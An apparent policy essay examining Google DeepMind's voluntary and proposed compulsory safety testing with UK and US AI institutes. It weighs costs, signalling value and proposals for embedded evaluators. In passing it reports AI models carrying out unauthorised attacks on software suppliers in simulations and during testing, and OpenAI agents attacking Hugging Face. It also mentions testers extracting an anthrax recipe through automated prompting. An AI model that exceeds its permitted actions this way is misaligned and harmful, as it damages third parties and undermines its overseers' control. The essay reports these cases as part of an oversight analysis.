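People also move from government to AI companies. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Clifford's case involves neither UK AISI nor Google DeepMind, but Britain has few people with this expertise, so similar conflicts could easily arise at UK AISI.

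The institute's publications are the best evidence that its dependence on AI companies has not stopped it from criticising their models. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during the institute's own testing. Both models are main products of companies that give the institute access voluntarily.

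### Gemini is missing from the list

UK AISI has published findings about many named models, but no title or summary in its list of posts names a Gemini model. By late October 2026 its evaluations included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, three more Claude models in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. It had also named Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The only title that mentions Google DeepMind announces its research memorandum with UK AISI. Gemini may appear inside some of the posts, since several summaries describe tests on groups of models without naming them, including one on seven models in simulated networks.

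The most specific public finding about Gemini comes from The New York Times, which reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Gemini. The newspaper did not say which version of Gemini had the gaps, how serious they were compared with Claude's, or whether Google had closed them.

The same reporters watched four of the institute's experts get a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot by sending it thousands of automated prompts. The reporters agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. That is sensible until the company fixes the flaw, but there is less reason for secrecy afterwards.

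Google may have asked for more confidentiality than its rivals did, though any terms it agreed with the institute did not stop a minister from confirming the test of Argon. Or the institute may have chosen to write about other models because they reached new levels of ability first. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in September 2026, de Zoete wrote that the institute tests models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This would explain the attention to Mythos and Astra in 2026. It explains the silence on Gemini 2.5 Pro less well, because that model was arguably the most capable available when Google released it.

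If the institute's priorities caused the gap, Google isn't to blame for it. But Google could fill it by agreeing to the kind of report that OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted. The public knows that UK AISI tests Gemini and has found problems, but has to rely on Google to learn whether the latest model is safer than the last.

### Washington asks to test first

UK AISI's access to American models looked secure in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave it Mythos in April, when no other government organisation outside the United States had the model, and the institute published its findings six days after the announcement. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

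That same month the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and for the first time left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, a week earlier.

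On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies had launched three models two days before. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The official's reason was that the companies are American.

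Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* also reports that the stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A government that expects a model to find new ways into its networks has good reason to fix them first. Each additional organization that holds a model is also another place it could leak from, and UK AISI had let test agents reach the live internet in July.

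If a company released a model the day a 30-day American review ended, UK AISI would have had no time to test it before release, despite being the better-funded tester. Britain would bear the risk, because criminals could use the model to attack British hospitals and ministries as soon as it was public.

OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that Anthropic had written earlier, when it released Mythos 5.1, that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. According to the Greek site, the companies had to choose between withholding their models from the British institute and displeasing the White House.

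Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that an official confirmed the request, but that the British government said UK AISI "continues to work closely" with Washington and the companies. De Zoete had already acknowledged in his letter that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, but added that it still had some of the world's most capable models before release.

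### What Google did with Argon

None of these reports says that the White House made the same request to Google. When Politico published its story, Google had not yet announced Argon, its most powerful model. But the official described a policy for every new frontier model from an American company, so Google probably faced the same expectation as OpenAI and Anthropic, whether or not it received a formal request.

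Google's next actions were consistent with this. When it announced Argon, it offered the US government early access, but AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* mentions none for Britain. The Tribune reports that Narayan confirmed the British tests 12 days later, after talks with Washington and the laboratories, including a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations in New York.

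This order of events suggests that the Americans tested the model before the British did, but Narayan did not say when UK AISI received it. If the institute got it only shortly before he spoke, its testers had little time before the reported launch the next day.

Google can also say that it kept its promise of "priority technical access", because the wording is so vague that Google could meet it by putting UK AISI ahead of the public but behind the US government.

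Even a firmer promise might not have helped, because Google could not lawfully share a model if an American export restriction like the one in June forbade it. Withholding a future Gemini model from UK AISI under such an order would be weak evidence about Google's commitment to testing. Whether Google argued for British access before any order came would be better evidence. Narayan mentioned talks with the laboratories but did not say what Google had asked Washington for.

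Asked how secure the institute's access was, he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reports. But he was very confident that British testers would get the latest generation of models.

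## What testing costs Google, what it gains, and how it responds to compulsory testing

Google shares its models with the institutes voluntarily, so what it gives up to do this is some evidence of how much it cares about the risks. Testing also benefits the company, and a firm indifferent to the risks would want most of the same benefits. Some of these sacrifices and benefits are documented, but observers have to infer the rest.

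| Cost or gain | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Cost: staff time | Some of the work is documented; its price is inferred |
| Cost: delayed releases | Documented for Anthropic and OpenAI; inferred for Google |
| Cost: leaks of secrets | Documented as a worry at Anthropic and OpenAI; inferred for Google's tests |
| Cost: embarrassing findings | Documented, but mild so far |
| Gain: free expert testing | The tests are documented; improvements to Gemini are inferred |
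| Gain: credibility | Praise for a Google DeepMind policy proposal is documented; credit for the testing itself is inferred |
| Gain: good relations with a government customer | The commercial ties are documented; their link with testing is inferred |
| Gain: a voice in standards | Documented as part of the US institute's role |
| Gain: a voluntary alternative to law | Inferred |

### What testing costs

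Google's staff have to prepare a model for outside testers, answer their questions and check their findings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they also wrote the reports and rated the harmful outputs that private testers had collected. As a purely hypothetical illustration of scale, a government test that took 20 employees three months would cost Google $5 million if each employee cost $1 million a year.

Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the company's investment in AI over the previous two years at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if that meant only $200 billion, the hypothetical $5 million testing bill would be one part in 40,000. But people who understand both the model and the danger are harder to find than money, so the main drawback of testing may be the other safety work they put off.

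Delayed releases could be a far greater burden. When Washington restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners, then released it publicly after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

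Both companies lost time because of government pressure, which a company could face with or without a testing agreement. Google's only possible delay was to Argon, which the review may have held back for weeks or not at all.

If a new model brought in an extra $100 million a week (another invented figure), a 30-day wait would cost Google about $430 million. Testing would cost almost nothing if it happened while Google was finishing other preparations. Handing over a model is therefore cheap, but promising to wait for the findings could be very expensive. Google has published a vague promise to hand over models, but no promise to wait for the findings.

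The risk of leaks also depends on the type of access. Testers who use Gemini on Google's servers never hold the weights, so they could leak information about its abilities and flaws but not the model itself. Evaluators who work inside a company can learn much more.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters reporting, says that Anthropic and OpenAI fear independent evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. Google has similar secrets, and the double-blind pilot that Isaac and colleagues describe is partly meant to reduce this risk.

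Testing has caused Google little embarrassment so far, because UK AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and the congressional auditors did not say which of their detailed findings concerned Gemini. The auditors' report may still prove expensive for the whole industry. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan promised an early hearing and possibly compulsory testing before release.

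### What Google gets in return

British and American taxpayers pay for the institutes' staff, and good testers are scarce and in demand. According to a CNBC report, reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, yet it has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

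UK AISI has about twice as many people, and it can use classified knowledge that Google could not buy. Its testing is valuable even to a company that cares only about its products, because customers dislike insecure software. How much the testing has improved Gemini isn't public.

Google may also gain credibility. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised Demis Hassabis's proposal for an American standards body, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis also expects the tests to confer status, and told Axios that being designated a frontier laboratory would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". However, the praise was for a proposal, and Google has told the public too little about its existing tests to earn much credit for them.

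Both governments are also customers or potential customers. Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI* reports that Google has promised to invest £5 billion in Britain and had already agreed to help modernise outdated government computer systems. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which gives UK AISI priority access, also covers a possible Gemini product for civil servants. It says the parties do not intend to create a conflict of interest in future purchasing. That may keep purchasing decisions fair, but ministers could still view Google more favourably because it has been helpful.

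Google has agreed to let the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, use its models. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from the company, says he tried and failed to stop the agreement. thezvi describes the permitted uses as "essentially whatever the government wants", including autonomous weapons. This is a critic's description, but it suggests how much business Google might lose if its relations with the government deteriorated. There is no evidence that Google agreed to testing to protect that business.

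Cooperation also gives Google a say in how governments measure risk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists "best practice development" among the American institute's work with industry. Google's engineers know things about large models that officials don't, so their advice can improve tests, but it could also steer them towards methods that suit Gemini.

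Voluntary testing may also reduce the pressure for a law, because a government that already receives new models has less reason to spend time on legislation that compels companies to provide them. Google might want this, but that motive is an inference, and Hassabis has publicly asked for the opposite.

### When an agreement separates two kinds of company

The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of costly signals in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can't see ability, but a degree can reveal it if less able people find the degree too hard to be worth the higher wage. Similarly, the public can't see whether a company is worried about its models. Agreeing to government testing reveals this only if signing is worthwhile for a worried company but not for an unworried one.

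Let B be the benefit of signing the agreement, C₁ the cost to a concerned company and C₂ the cost to an unconcerned one. When C₁ < B < C₂, only the concerned company gains by signing, so signing distinguishes it from the unconcerned one.

A testing agreement can burden an unconcerned company more than a concerned one, even if the two are the same size. A concerned company wants to know about dangerous flaws and would have fixed them anyway, so a bad test result is partly useful to it. For an unconcerned company, the same result only adds expense and delay. The difference grows the more the agreement obliges a company to act on bad results.

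The numbers below are invented and could stand for millions of dollars. For simplicity, the benefit stays the same throughout, although a stronger promise would probably earn more trust.

| Promise | Benefit | Cost if concerned | Cost if unconcerned | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share models before launch and decide alone what to do about the findings | 50 | 5 | 10 | Both |
| Also publish the findings and fix serious flaws before launch | 50 | 30 | 80 | Only the concerned company |
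| Also postpone the launch for a year after any serious finding | 50 | 120 | 200 | Neither |

A simple calculation shows how much an observer should learn from a signature, though real companies don't divide neatly into concerned and unconcerned. Suppose the observer initially thinks the two are equally likely. If 95 per cent of concerned companies and 85 per cent of unconcerned ones would sign, a signature raises the probability that a company is concerned from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53 per cent. If only 20 per cent of unconcerned companies would sign, the probability rises to about 83 per cent.

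When nearly every company signs, an observer can learn more from a refusal than from a signature. With the first set of figures, only 5 per cent of concerned companies and 15 per cent of unconcerned ones would refuse, so a refusal lowers the probability that a company is concerned to 25 per cent.

### Five signatures in May 2026

When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with the American institute, all five leading American developers had partnerships with it, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's were continuing, Axios reported. The five had very different records on outside testing. For example, OpenAI had named nine testers of its leading model, while xAI had named none.

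If companies with such different habits all accept an agreement, it probably places little burden on any of them. NIST also announced no duty to delay a release. The agreement therefore looks most like the first row of the table, and signing it should hardly change anyone's opinion of Google's motives.

The prospect of compulsory tests made the signature even less informative. It raised the benefit of volunteering shown in the table without changing the costs, so more unconcerned companies would sign.

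This argument doesn't show that Google is unconcerned, since a company very worried about misaligned AI would have signed the same document. It does mean that evidence of Google's concern has to come from conduct that rivals did not match. One example is the early access that Google gave UK AISI after Bletchley Park, though Google DeepMind's London base probably made this easier for Google than for its rivals.

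### A cheap practice can still reduce risk

Someone who cares more about the public than about Google's character could argue that its motives don't matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government test finds 20 per cent of a model's serious flaws and the developer fixes them all. The number of serious flaws that reach the public falls by 20 per cent, whether the developer acted out of conscience or to please the government. If the developer fixes only half of the flaws found, the number falls by 10 per cent. OpenAI fixed flaws after government tests of its own models, which shows that such gains are real for at least one company.

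Undemanding terms also make it easier to get every company to sign. A demanding agreement that only one concerned company signs may reveal a lot about that company but leave the other four models untested. The terms in the first row of the table are a poor signal but could still be the better safety policy.

A practice that everyone follows can then become a norm that is hard to abandon. Before May 2026, few people would have noticed that Google had no published agreement with the American institute. If Google withdrew now, reporters would ask why, and officials might remember the withdrawal when they next considered a contract or a law. When Anthropic left UK AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, newspapers in several countries covered it, even though Anthropic had been among the institute's most open partners.

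But observers can only enforce a norm if they can see whether Google follows it, and Google doesn't have to publish which models it submits, how long the testers have or how many safeguards it removes. It could cut the testing time from four weeks to four days and still describe itself as a full participant. NIST says the parties drafted the agreements to be flexible so that they could respond to advances in AI, but that flexibility would also let them do less.

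A weak norm could even do harm if politicians accept it instead of something better. Rishi Sunak hosted the Bletchley Park summit as prime minister and now advises Anthropic. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* quotes him as saying in September 2026: "Voluntary testing before release was right for 2023. It isn't enough now." If he is right, a company's attitude to compulsory tests shows its commitment better than its participation in voluntary ones.

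### Europe's code of practice

Google made its first decision of this kind in Europe, announcing at the end of July 2025 that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law.

The code's safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm. Signatories must test such a model themselves and also bring in qualified independent evaluators. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they started looking early and still couldn't find a suitable evaluator. The evaluators can be private firms, so Google could meet the requirement without involving any government. But the AI Act itself lets the European Commission evaluate a model and demand access to it.

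This goes further than either of Google's agreements with the institutes, because it makes outside evaluation the rule and the company has to justify an exception. Google signed the code with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the law and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He also objected to requirements that might expose trade secrets, which is one of the main drawbacks of outside testing for Google.

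The signature is modest evidence of commitment. Meta refused to sign, so not every large developer found the terms acceptable. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed too, and a company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and prove its compliance another way. Signing may well have been the easier choice for Google even if it had no concern about the risks.

### Hassabis asks for a compulsory test

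In July 2026, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's most detailed statement on compulsory testing. It proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, which is private and funded by the industry it supervises but answers to a federal regulator.

The new body would first set benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. Developers would then voluntarily share those models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the body had shown that its method was "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass the review before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

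The reviewers would test for dangers in cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every three months, at first consulting the developers and later writing tests the developers had not seen. Hassabis also wants models to keep producing reasoning that people can read, and he would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

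Under the compulsory stage, Google would lose its current freedom to release a model regardless of what the institutes find, and a failed test could keep Gemini out of the company's home market. The industry, including Google, would probably also pay most of the cost of testing, which taxpayers now fund. An executive who only wanted to avoid regulation would not have needed to propose any of this.

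Hassabis also gave a practical reason for it. He told the Los Angeles Times (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026) that Google talks to the government and the AI security institutes as its new models reach certain scores, but that doing so "in an ad hoc fashion isn't very sustainable in the longer term". Washington had just frozen a rival's models without any established procedure. A company can reasonably prefer a strict rule it can plan for to a lenient system in which an official might intervene at any time.

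Google could also gain an advantage over competitors. The rules would cover open and closed frontier models from every country but exempt start-ups with weaker models. Open-weight developers might find the tests much harder to pass than Google would, because their users can strip out safeguards. Removable safeguards do make a model more dangerous, so Google's advantage isn't a good argument against the tests, but it gives even a company unconcerned about safety a reason to support them.

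The voluntary stage would change very little. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that the US government was already pressing developers to submit models a month before release. Hassabis writes that formal rules "could" quickly follow, but he sets no date for the compulsory stage and doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were good enough. If an industry-funded body made that decision, the companies might keep the voluntary stage going for years.

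thezvi collects other problems that critics have raised. Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, warned that companies might capture a body modelled on FINRA. thezvi agrees, and adds that stockbrokers also answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public regulator with legal powers, so AI would need an equivalent. Eli Tyre asked whether a company could avoid the tests by using a powerful model only internally. The essay doesn't answer this, so the proposal may have the same gap as the existing agreements.

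Hassabis also gave up little by publishing his essay. Congress had not passed any major AI law at the time, so he could support a strict test without expecting to face one soon. He hoped the body would start work before the end of 2026. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), CNN reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment, and that his essay had prompted the talks. Joining these talks goes further than publishing an essay, but falls far short of submitting to a test that Google could fail.

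Google could adopt some of the proposal on its own. It could promise both institutes 30 days with every frontier model and agree not to launch until they had reported. Hassabis might answer that a company that waits alone loses customers to those that don't, and that a common rule would prevent this. That is a good argument for a law, but it applies less to the parts that take almost no time, such as naming the testers and publishing the dates they received the model.

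### State laws, Congress and Britain

American states have moved faster than Congress. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. One sets up a framework for these organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had backed both bills in August, Formosa Deportiva reports. OpenAI endorsed them only on the day Newsom signed them.

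OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer federal requirements but that California could "help establish the rules of the road" in the meantime. He had also told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, that OpenAI supported the bill's provision on independent verification.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, all want national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. A company could equally take this position because it wants one strong test instead of several inconsistent ones, or because it hopes a mild federal law will override tougher laws in states such as California, New York and Illinois. Hassabis's essay does not mention the states, so it doesn't help to decide between these readings.

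Telling the readings apart requires knowing what Google did about a specific bill that imposed a specific duty. A company that wants compulsory tests could support a state law until Congress acts, as Lehane said OpenAI would. A company can also express general support for a future federal system without taking a position on such a state law.

Hassabis also doesn't mention a British law in the essay. He proposes that the standards body work with American agencies and national laboratories, and he hopes other countries will later agree on shared standards. He gives UK AISI no role, so his plan would not give British testers a legal right to see a Gemini model. The plan might even make testing before release harder for them, because the American review would become compulsory.

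### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mint, the companies agreed to four layers of control in a single page:

1. They track their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including threats in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
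2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody deals with the problems they reveal.
3. Independent external auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

On paper, this covers more of Google DeepMind's stated concern than the government tests do, because it includes alignment and starts during training, before outsiders test the finished model. The board committee could also help, because directors who receive a written warning find it harder to claim later that they weren't told. Google's own framework refers only to an unnamed governance function.

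But each company still picks its own auditors and controls what the public learns. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House presented it as a way to encourage self-regulation, though the measures could later become law. Six companies, including xAI and Meta, signed at the same ceremony, so the signature has the same problem as the one in May.

Mint reports that in a post about the accord, Pichai highlighted Google's testing and red-teaming to detect "misuse or misalignment" before products reach the market. That emphasis leaves out the period when only Google employees use a model.

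### Outside evaluators inside the company

Two and a half weeks before the accord, Amodei had made a more demanding offer. He promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems so they could check its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Hassabis wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work, and referred readers to his own proposal for a standards body. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) notes that he did not commit Google DeepMind to giving outsiders access. The company does not appear to have matched the promise since, although the accord commits it to some form of outside audit.

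Embedded evaluators could fill the largest gap in government testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI and elsewhere, argues that many risks depend on how a developer uses and supervises a model internally. The researchers recommend first assessing how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. They want continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every three months.

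Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same case, noting that testing the final version of a model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services and would benefit from the change, but its example is a good one. Google's internal use of Argon before the public launch poses the same difficulty.

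Anthropic has gone furthest. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions to protect material such as customer data and model architecture details.

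The terms had been in dispute until shortly before. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo, for example, has a team of six for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Even this reduced version lets outsiders examine training data, unreleased models and records of internal use,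 none of which Google's published commitments offer to an institute.

By the logic of costly signals, these arrangements are better evidence than an agreement to share models before launch, because they expose more secrets and a company can't easily predict what an outsider will find after months in its offices. But both companies also had more to gain than Google, because they had reputations to repair. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and researchers had issued public warnings when they left Anthropic.

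A serious argument for Google's approach is that it should make testers harder to punish for unfavourable reports. Hassabis would put them outside the company and under federal oversight, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what would happen to an auditor who published an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common fund.

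But Google could do both by admitting outside evaluators now and supporting a public body that might replace them later. It could also invite UK AISI staff to work inside Google DeepMind on the terms that METR has at Anthropic. They would not depend on Google for their salaries, and they could study a new Gemini model during training and while only Google's employees were using it.
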